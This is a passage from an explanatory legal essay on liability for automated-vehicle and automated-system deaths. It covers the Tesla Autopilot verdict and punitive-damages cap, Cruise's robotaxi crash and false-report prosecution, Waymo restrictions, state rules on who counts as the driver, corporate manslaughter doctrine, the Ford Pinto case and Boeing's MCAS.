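The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla pointed to pages of warnings in the manual and a reminder on the screen each time a driver switched on automatic steering. McGee had never read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury if nobody read it. Bloom still let the claim go to trial, partly because the warnings might be hard to find in a manual that drivers had to read on the car's touchscreen.

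### What vehicle data can prove

The car's logs helped both sides. They showed McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, which supported Tesla, but they also showed the 23 strikeouts and that the car had detected obstacles without sounding an alert.

The number of warnings was also open to argument. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds before the crash. The court's order records a visual alert 66 seconds before the crash, which told McGee that the cruise control would not brake. It records no other until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off with another visual alert. The two accounts can both be true if the remaining alerts came in the first nine seconds of those 75. In that case, McGee drove for more than a minute between the last two alerts.

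Logs do not always show why software behaved as it did. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or they had failed independently.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol, and three of their witnesses testified only about this. Tesla answered that the relevant data had survived and that Bloom had found neither bad faith nor any harm to the plaintiffs' case. Tesla says Bloom eventually ruled that the issue had no bearing on punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Cummings then told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her guess is weak evidence of what jurors thought, but if they did punish Tesla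 for something that happened after the crash and injured nobody, the company has a fair complaint.

A manufacturer often holds the best evidence about a crash for which it may have to pay. In Katy, Tesla's executives gave their account publicly while Butler was facing a new charge, and the NTSB's finding later supported what they said about the accelerator. A driver may need the same kind of evidence to clear himself. The Gardena families alleged in their lawsuits that Riad's car had accelerated suddenly and unintentionally. If that was true, he had a defence, and pedal data would have been the obvious way to test the claim.

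### Marketing and the driver's state of mind

Before McGee bought his car, Tesla stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Parts of the commercial were staged, and a Tesla crashed during filming. In 2017, Musk said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

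There is less evidence that many drivers believed this. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Cummings knew of no study showing that the name confused people. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the court criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers as "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

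A driver who believed the marketing would have a partial defence to a charge of recklessness. If he honestly thought the car would brake for anything in its way, he did not consciously disregard the danger of looking down. He could still be guilty of criminal negligence if his belief was grossly unreasonable. The marketing would be relevant there too, because a mistake is easier to excuse when the manufacturer encouraged it.

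McGee's testimony shows how hard this defence would be to use. He thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which might have answered a charge based on hitting the Tahoe. But he also knew that the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights and that he had to, so he would have had no excuse for running the stop sign. Each strikeout would also have helped a prosecutor, because it recorded that the car had warned him to pay attention.

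In a civil case, the driver's trust in the system can count against the manufacturer, as it did in Bloom's ruling on causation. But she dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. A driver's family is better placed to bring that kind of claim. Genesis Mendoza died in 2023 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a fire engine on a California freeway. According to a Chinese trade report, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to proceed, and Tesla settled before trial on confidential terms.

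Tesla buyers have also sued over its promises in cases where no one was hurt. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that the company again contests reliance, arguing that there is no proof every buyer in the class saw the statement in question.

### The verdict

After a three-week trial, the jury found in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% at fault and McGee 67%, according to the legal services company Expert Institute. The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla had to pay only its share of these compensatory damages.

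| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. Tesla bore a third of the fault, so if it had owed only compensation, it would have owed a third of the plaintiffs' losses. Punitive damages raised the amount to nearly twice their total losses. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

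### Punitive damages as the civil form of recklessness

To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff must show intentional misconduct or gross negligence, not just a defective product. The statute defines gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives or safety. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. For carmakers, Florida's Supreme Court requires "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Punitive damages are the closest thing in civil law to a conviction for recklessness, because they depend on a similar state of mind and are meant to punish and deter.

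The jury had to decide what Tesla had known. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent the recommendation to six companies, including Tesla, and Tesla did not respond. Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had been warned, could have geofenced Autopilot, and chose not to in order to develop its product and maximise profit.

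Tesla replied that it had studied how drivers might misuse the system and introduced the strikeout rule in 2016 to deter them. These steps are evidence that Tesla was not indifferent, but also that it knew drivers were ignoring the warnings. McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that the rule did little to stop the most determined of them.

Tesla's best argument comes from another Florida case, *Tesla v. Banner*. In February 2025, a state appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over a similar crash, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom distinguished the case because the Benavides plaintiffs had more evidence of what Tesla knew and of what other manufacturers could already do. Tesla says her rulings at trial removed that difference, because she excluded the NTSB's conclusions and held that Musk's statements and the handling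 of the data could not support punitive damages. The evidence about General Motors is harder for Tesla to dismiss, because geofencing was available even if no car had every feature the plaintiffs wanted.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). It also argued that one unsupported theory of liability would be enough for a new trial, because nobody could tell which theory the jury had accepted. Bloom refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

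Even if Tesla remains liable, it may owe much less. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about whether to triple the full $129 million or Tesla's $42.57 million share. Tripling the full amount gives a cap of $387 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award intact, while tripling Tesla's share would reduce the award to $127.71 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its compensatory share.

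| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Total owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 |

Tesla has a reasonable case for the lower cap. The statute refers to compensatory damages "awarded", and the judgment awarded the plaintiffs $42.57 million from Tesla. If the cap were based on the full loss, a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

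In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least apply the lower cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. About three weeks before the filing, the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The firm has many clients, and nobody has shown that the donation was connected to Tesla.

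### Could a prosecutor charge Tesla?

No prosecutor appears to have charged Tesla over a death. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Krisher and Dazio in 2022 that the company could be "criminally, civilly or morally culpable" if it had put a dangerous technology on the road. The Benavides jury has since found that Tesla's conduct involved a degree of fault that Florida's courts equate with the degree required for manslaughter.

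A criminal case would still be much harder to win. Prosecutors would have to prove the same fault beyond reasonable doubt, attribute it to the company, and persuade jurors to convict Tesla of a killing for which another jury assigned the driver two thirds of the fault. In Florida they would also have to contend with *Banner*, because if Tesla's design was not reckless enough to justify punitive damages, it was not reckless enough for manslaughter.

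## Driverless cars with no driver to charge: Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived but spent months in hospital, according to Mission Local (2024).

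The law treated the people at the wheel of the Teslas in Gardena and Key Largo as the drivers, however little attention they paid. The Cruise car had nobody inside. Federal prosecutors eventually charged Cruise with filing a false report about the crash, but not with injuring the woman.

### The crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the collision from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just set off from a traffic light when the woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed that lane. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic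 then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph.

She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately. The car sent the command to brake half a second later and was still going almost 19 mph when it hit her.

Few human drivers could have reacted in 0.78 seconds, so whether the car was at fault for hitting her depends on whether a court compares it with a human driver or with what a computer could have done. Koopman complains that Exponent switches between these standards. Exponent excuses the late braking because a human could not have done better, but excuses the earlier acceleration because the software confidently predicted that the road would be clear. The complaint is fair, because California drivers must slow down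 for a pedestrian on a crossing, however sure they are that she will be out of the way in time.

The dragging is hard to defend by either comparison. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over, so the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, not because it had recognised her, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

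Contractors in Arizona who assisted the cars remotely connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already pulling over. Unlike Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber car, they had only a slightly delayed video of a crash that had already happened, so it would have been difficult to blame them for the dragging. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the contractors or anyone at Cruise did.

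If the woman had died, prosecutors considering a homicide charge against Cruise would have had to show that its car, and not just the Nissan, contributed to her death, and that Cruise was grossly careless. The best candidate for gross carelessness is the decision to let a car move after hitting an object it couldn't identify. Waiting a few seconds for the remote workers would have been almost no burden, so the design was probably negligent under Judge Hand's formula. But Cruise had a respectable reason for clearing the road quickly, because San Francisco had complained for months that its stalled cars were blocking traffic and getting in the way of firefighters. The choice therefore looks more like a bad compromise than indifference to life.

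### The false report

A message in Cruise's internal chat stated clearly at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company briefed regulators and journalists that day. Cruise showed San Francisco officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them, but it gave journalists a video that ended at the impact.

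State and federal regulators received incomplete accounts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October (California DMV, 2023). In its report, Quinn Emanuel partly blames a poor internet connection for the incomplete accounts.

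NHTSA also held a video call with Cruise on 3 October. Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging, then tried to play the full video, but technical problems kept that part from showing. They sent NHTSA a copy the same day. Companies must also file a written report within one day of such a crash, describing what happened before, during and after it, and must file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that neither of Cruise's reports mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

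In November 2024 the Justice Department charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the deferred prosecution agreement that settled the charge. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If Cruise breaks the agreement within three years, prosecutors can prosecute the original charge.

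The prosecutors said they had agreed to defer the case partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available. The employees Cruise held responsible had also left. The Justice Department announced no charges against any of them.

It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise meant to deceive NHTSA. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel concluded the evidence it had seen did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise was paying the firm, but its conclusion has independent support, because Cruise sent NHTSA a video of the dragging before filing the report, which a company trying to hide it would hardly have done. On the other hand, a paralegal drafted the report, and messages show that Cruise's deputy general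 counsel and its communications director both approved a version of the narrative that left out the dragging. Cruise's admission doesn't settle the question of intent, since the company needed to regain regulators' trust and had good commercial reasons to avoid a trial.

The false-report charge was still much easier to bring than a charge over the injury would have been. Prosecutors had a form that omitted an important fact and messages showing who knew it. They did not have to prove that a design decision was grossly careless or that it had caused a particular injury. It was also easier to hold the company responsible, because under the usual federal rule a company is guilty of any crime an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. By contrast, Arizona prosecutors would probably have had to find fault in one of Uber's senior managers.

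Two civil regulators also penalised Cruise for omitting information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required two years of extra reporting on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked it to explain why it should not pay more.

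| When | Who | What Cruise paid or lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Its permits to run cars without a driver | Unsafe vehicles and misleading the DMV |
| By May 2024 | The injured woman | $8 million to $12 million, according to Fortune (2024) | Settlement of her civil claim |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information |
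| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 | False record |

The three government penalties total $2.11 million, about a fifth of what Cruise reportedly paid the woman. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. The company stopped carrying passengers, cut 24% of its staff and never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition.

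### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, but in the two cases most like the ones above, a human driver started the collision.

In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a row of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo was standing still, so its software played no part in causing the death. Waymo's responsibility is less clear in a second case. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man in Dallas late on 7 August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo could still be liable even though another driver started the collision. A court would have to decide whether a properly designed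 car could have avoided the man and whether the second impact contributed to his death.

No American authority appears to have attributed a death to an error by a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and no prosecutor appears to have charged a company with homicide over such a death. (In Tempe, Vasquez was in the driver's seat.) The law on such deaths is therefore untested.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raises the question of fault more directly. During the morning drop-off, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo going 17 mph braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services,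 something Cruise's contractors had apparently not done.

Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account doesn't include an impact speed. Even if Waymo is right, its comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly because there were children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before that point.

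According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash to find out whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time. The question resembles the test for ordinary negligence, but the agency is looking for a defect in Waymo's system, not deciding whether Waymo owes the girl compensation.

Waymo received its heaviest sanction over incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a freeway section south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, though they can still use other roads.

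KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones in May, after which the DMV imposed an earlier set of restrictions and Waymo took corrective action. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to fix the problem. If one of its cars now drove into a construction zone and killed a worker, a prosecutor could argue that Waymo's managers knew about the danger and that their fix had failed. That would be better evidence of recklessness than anything in the Cruise crash, which Cruise's staff seem not to have imagined beforehand. The evidence would be weaker if Waymo had kept its cars off freeways until it had good reason to think the new fix worked. Waymo has suspended its freeway service in every market, although the order applies only to California.

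### Who counts as the driver

Traffic laws were written on the assumption that a police officer can ticket somebody. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. States have dealt with this problem in different ways.

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. That definition works badly for a taxi fleet. A passenger who presses a start button has arguably engaged the technology, but few people would hold the passenger responsible if the car ran a red light. A Waymo employee who sends a car out in the morning has no control over how it drives in the afternoon.

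The state has since added a way to hold the company accountable without deciding who was driving. Under regulations the DMV approved in April 2026, police can cite the company for its cars' moving violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Since July, they have done this with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record of the violation, which the department can use when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

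Arizona treats the automated driving system as the driver under traffic law, and the company responsible for the vehicle can receive the citation. Texas treats the system's owner as the operator, whether or not the owner is in the car. Waymo can therefore get an ordinary traffic ticket if one of its cars runs a red light in Phoenix or Dallas.

| State | Who counts as the driver when the seat is empty | What happens after a traffic violation |
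|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever causes the technology to engage | Police send the company a notice, which also goes to the DMV |
| Arizona | The automated driving system | The company can receive a citation |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system | The owner can receive a citation |

A ticket is a weak deterrent for a company of Alphabet's size. A fine of a few hundred dollars may change how a person drives, but for Waymo it is trivial next to the cost of rewriting software. California's notices carry no fine but could matter more, because a company that receives enough of them might lose its permit.

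None of these rules makes the company guilty of homicide when its car kills someone. The Texas rule applies "solely" to compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, while manslaughter is in the state's Penal Code and requires recklessness. Software has no state of mind that a court could call reckless, and an owner isn't reckless just because the law treats it as the car's operator. If a Waymo failed to detect the woman in the shop-front example and killed her on the crossing, police could cite Waymo for failing to yield. To convict it of a homicide offence, a prosecutor would still have to find a blameworthy decision by people at the company and attribute it to the company.

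Her family would be in a much better position in civil court than most families. They could sue Waymo for negligence or a defective product without worrying about whether it could pay. California requires driverless car companies to have at least $5 million available for damages, far more than the insurance it requires of an ordinary driver.

### Suspending a permit and punishing a person

Because driverless cars need permits, the state has a power over them that it doesn't have over Tesla's driver assistance, which anyone with an ordinary licence can use. The table compares California's use of this power with the prosecutions of Vasquez and of Kevin Aziz Riad, the Tesla driver in Gardena.

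| | Suspending or restricting a permit | Prosecuting a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the incident | 22 days for Cruise, six for Waymo | More than five years for Vasquez, about three and a half for Riad |
| What the state must show | An unreasonable risk to the public | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Harm | Not necessary | Necessary for homicide |
| Hearing | On request, after the suspension has begun | Before any punishment |
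| Who stops driving | Every car that the permit covers | One person, if the sentence includes a ban |
| When it ends | When the company has corrected the problem | When the sentence is complete |

The DMV did not have to prove much against Cruise. In its order, it inferred from a single crash that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. These grounds would be far too weak for imprisoning someone, but they are more reasonable for withdrawing permission to run a dangerous machine, especially as Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

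Suspending Waymo's whole fleet is also easier to justify than it first appears, because the cars share their software. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 of them used the same version as the car that hit the girl in Santa Monica, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Taking Riad off the road, by contrast, did nothing about other inattentive Tesla drivers, and there would have been no reason to ban them for what he did. But mistakenly suspending a fleet also does much more harm than mistakenly banning one driver. Passengers lose their rides, and if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, some of those passengers will end up in more dangerous vehicles.

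Acting on risk also avoids the problem of moral luck in Britain's offence of causing death by careless driving. The DMV restricted Waymo when its cars entered a construction zone, although they hit no one. A human driver who drove into one would probably get a ticket at most, unless he hit someone.

But a suspension is a poor way to punish. It lasts until the company fixes the fault, regardless of how serious the harm was, and it carries no moral condemnation. If a company knowingly deployed cars with a lethal flaw and fixed it within a week, the DMV would have little safety reason to keep them off the road. A family that wanted someone held criminally responsible for a death would still need a prosecutor to bring charges.

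The system also depends on companies telling regulators the truth, which is a strong reason to make lying to them a crime, as Britain has done in its law on self-driving vehicles. The DMV could act quickly against Waymo partly because a video of the company's car trying to pass the police had spread on social media. The DMV had no such help with Cruise and did not get the full video of the crash until ten days after their first meeting about it. During that time, Cruise's cars kept driving around San Francisco with the same software.

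## Manufacturers prosecuted over deaths: Ford, Boeing, Airbus

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise over a misleading crash report, not over the crash itself, in which its car dragged a woman. They had earlier charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator rather than with causing the 346 deaths in two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner.

Other prosecutors have charged manufacturers with homicide. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford in 1980, and a French appeal court convicted Airbus, along with Air France, in May 2026. A company can only notice or ignore a risk through the people who work for it, so such cases raise the question of whose knowledge or inaction counts as the company's. That question rarely comes up with drivers.

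### Whose fault counts as the company's

The federal rule that made Cruise answerable for what its employees did on the job is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The employee at fault can be junior or even breaking company policy, but normally someone must have had the guilty state of mind.

That is a problem when knowledge is spread across several people. One engineer might know that a sensor often fails, another that the software relies on it alone, and a training manager that nobody has told the operators. If none of them knows what the others know, none will realise that the machine is likely to kill someone.

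Some courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company, an idea known as collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeal court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. In 2010 another federal appeal court rejected this reasoning in a civil fraud case against a defence contractor, because it would let a jury find that a company knew its claims were false even if no employee did. The idea is also a poor fit for recklessness, because combining what employees knew doesn't show that any of them recognised the danger and carried on regardless.

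States prosecute most American homicides, and many require proof that a senior manager was at fault before a company can be convicted. Arizona's statute would probably have required this if prosecutors had charged Uber.

English judges used a similarly narrow rule, the identification doctrine, which treated the state of mind of a company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, as the company's own. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. A public inquiry found the operating company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The manslaughter case against it still failed in 1990, because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person had been grossly negligent, and the judge would not let them combine several people's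 failings.

Small companies were easier to convict. In 1994, a company that ran an activity centre became the first in England to be found guilty of manslaughter, after four teenagers died on one of its canoeing trips. Former staff had warned the managing director in writing about safety.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty director. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls "far below" what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers must have played a substantial part, but prosecutors can combine the failings of several of them. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and individuals cannot be guilty of the offence. Most of the companies convicted so far have been fairly small, so the senior management requirement may still protect large ones.

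Parliament later changed the rules for other crimes. Under a rule in force since December 2023, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to every offence. The extension could matter more for offences such as lying to a safety regulator than for homicide, because the 2007 Act abolished the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter for companies.

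The table applies these rules and France's to the company with the unreliable sensor. France's rule attributes offences to a company when its governing bodies or representatives commit them on its behalf.

| Rule | Is the company guilty of homicide? |
|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* (US federal courts) | Not if the offence requires recklessness, because none of the three employees appreciated the danger |
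| Collective knowledge (some US courts) | Possibly |
| Identification doctrine (England before the 2007 Act) | No, unless a director was also grossly negligent |
| 2007 Act (Britain) | Yes, if senior managers' failure to bring the facts together was a substantial part of a gross breach |
| French Penal Code | Probably, if the company's leaders or representatives negligently failed to act on the risk |

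### Indiana v. Ford

On 10 August 1978, a van driver looked down for a cigarette and hit the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. The Pinto caught fire, and the fire killed Judy Ulrich, 18, her sister Lyn, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. Michael Cosentino, the county prosecutor, charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, each with a maximum fine of $10,000.

The law the prosecutor relied on had taken effect 41 days before the crash, so he could not win a conviction just by showing that Ford had designed and sold a dangerous car years earlier. He had to prove that Ford was reckless during those 41 days in failing to repair the Pinto or warn its owners. Ford had a good answer, because it had announced a recall of 1.5 million cars in June and said it was carrying it out as quickly as it could, though the Ulrich family's recall notice arrived months after the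 crash.

Judge Harold Staffeldt excluded most of Ford's internal documents and its crash tests of earlier models, so the jurors saw little of the evidence that had made the Pinto notorious. A California jury had seen such evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a civil case about a fire in a 1972 Pinto. Ford's tests had shown that an impact at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank, and the possible fixes cost between about $2 and $15 per car. In 1978 that jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the California judge reduced to $3.5 million.

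The most famous Pinto document would have helped Cosentino less than its reputation suggests. In it, Ford staff in 1973 weighed the estimated cost of fitting 12.5 million vehicles with an $11 part to prevent fuel leaks against the value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles.

B = 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

P × L = (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $49.5 million

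On these figures, leaving out the part would not have been negligent under Judge Hand's formula. The analysis was also about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered vehicles from every American manufacturer. Ford had prepared it for the federal regulator, using the regulator's own estimate of the cost of a death. A document like this can still hurt a company in a criminal case, because a company that has counted the expected deaths cannot claim to have overlooked the risk. But the company can also use it to argue that the risk was justifiable.

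Cosentino also had difficulty proving causation. The prosecution argued that the Pinto had been moving, so the van was going only about 30 miles per hour faster, and that a well-designed small car would not have burned. Ford called two hospital workers who testified that Judy Ulrich had told them before she died that she had stopped. If she had, the van hit the Pinto at about 50 miles per hour, which Ford said would have ruptured the tank of any comparable car. In that case, repairing the Pinto might not have saved anyone. The jury deliberated for four days and acquitted Ford in March 1980.

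The excluded documents would have strengthened the evidence that Ford knew about the danger, but they could not show what Ford did in July 1978 or how fast the Pinto was going. A memo from that month showing that an executive had delayed the recall to save money would have helped Cosentino more than all the design papers.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose rise during a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally make such a turn, but regulators test it. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), MCAS could at first activate only in such turns, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the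 range down to Mach 0.2, so that it could also activate around take-off and landing.

MCAS relied on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS activated again a few seconds later.

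On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after it took off from Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, largely because of a decision about training. One part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether an aircraft is airworthy, while another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need. Boeing wanted the group to require only a course that pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours, because simulator training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The group provisionally agreed in August 2016, believing that MCAS activated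 only in the high-speed turn.

That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Boeing admitted that the two men then hid the change from the Aircraft Evaluation Group and got the group to delete MCAS from its report.

### Why the charge was fraud

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. As in the Cruise case, the charge did not require them to prove anything about the design or the cause of the crashes. Boeing accepted responsibility for what the two Boeing pilots had done.

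The U.S. Department of Justice gave its reasons for not charging manslaughter in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in November 2024. The federal offence applies only within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States", which includes federal land and some ships and aircraft on or over the high seas, and neither crash happened there. The Department also ruled out a charge of aircraft-part fraud resulting in death, because a judge had held in a related case that MCAS was not an aircraft "part". (Boeing had agreed in 2021 that it was.)

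Officials had given relatives a different impression at a meeting earlier in 2024. According to Farrell and Versprille, an unnamed attendee recalled the officials saying they did not think they could prove either offence beyond reasonable doubt. The letter's explanation is more convincing for manslaughter than for the other offence, because the location of the crashes would have ruled out a manslaughter charge however good the evidence was.

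If a 737 MAX had crashed in Indiana, a local prosecutor could have considered charging Boeing with reckless homicide, as Cosentino did with Ford. Boeing's defence would have included the fact that it told the FAA's airworthiness staff it had extended MCAS. But investigators for a congressional committee found a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". A prosecutor who could prove that a senior manager knew about both and approved the design anyway would have had a strong case for recklessness. The published evidence does not seem to show this.

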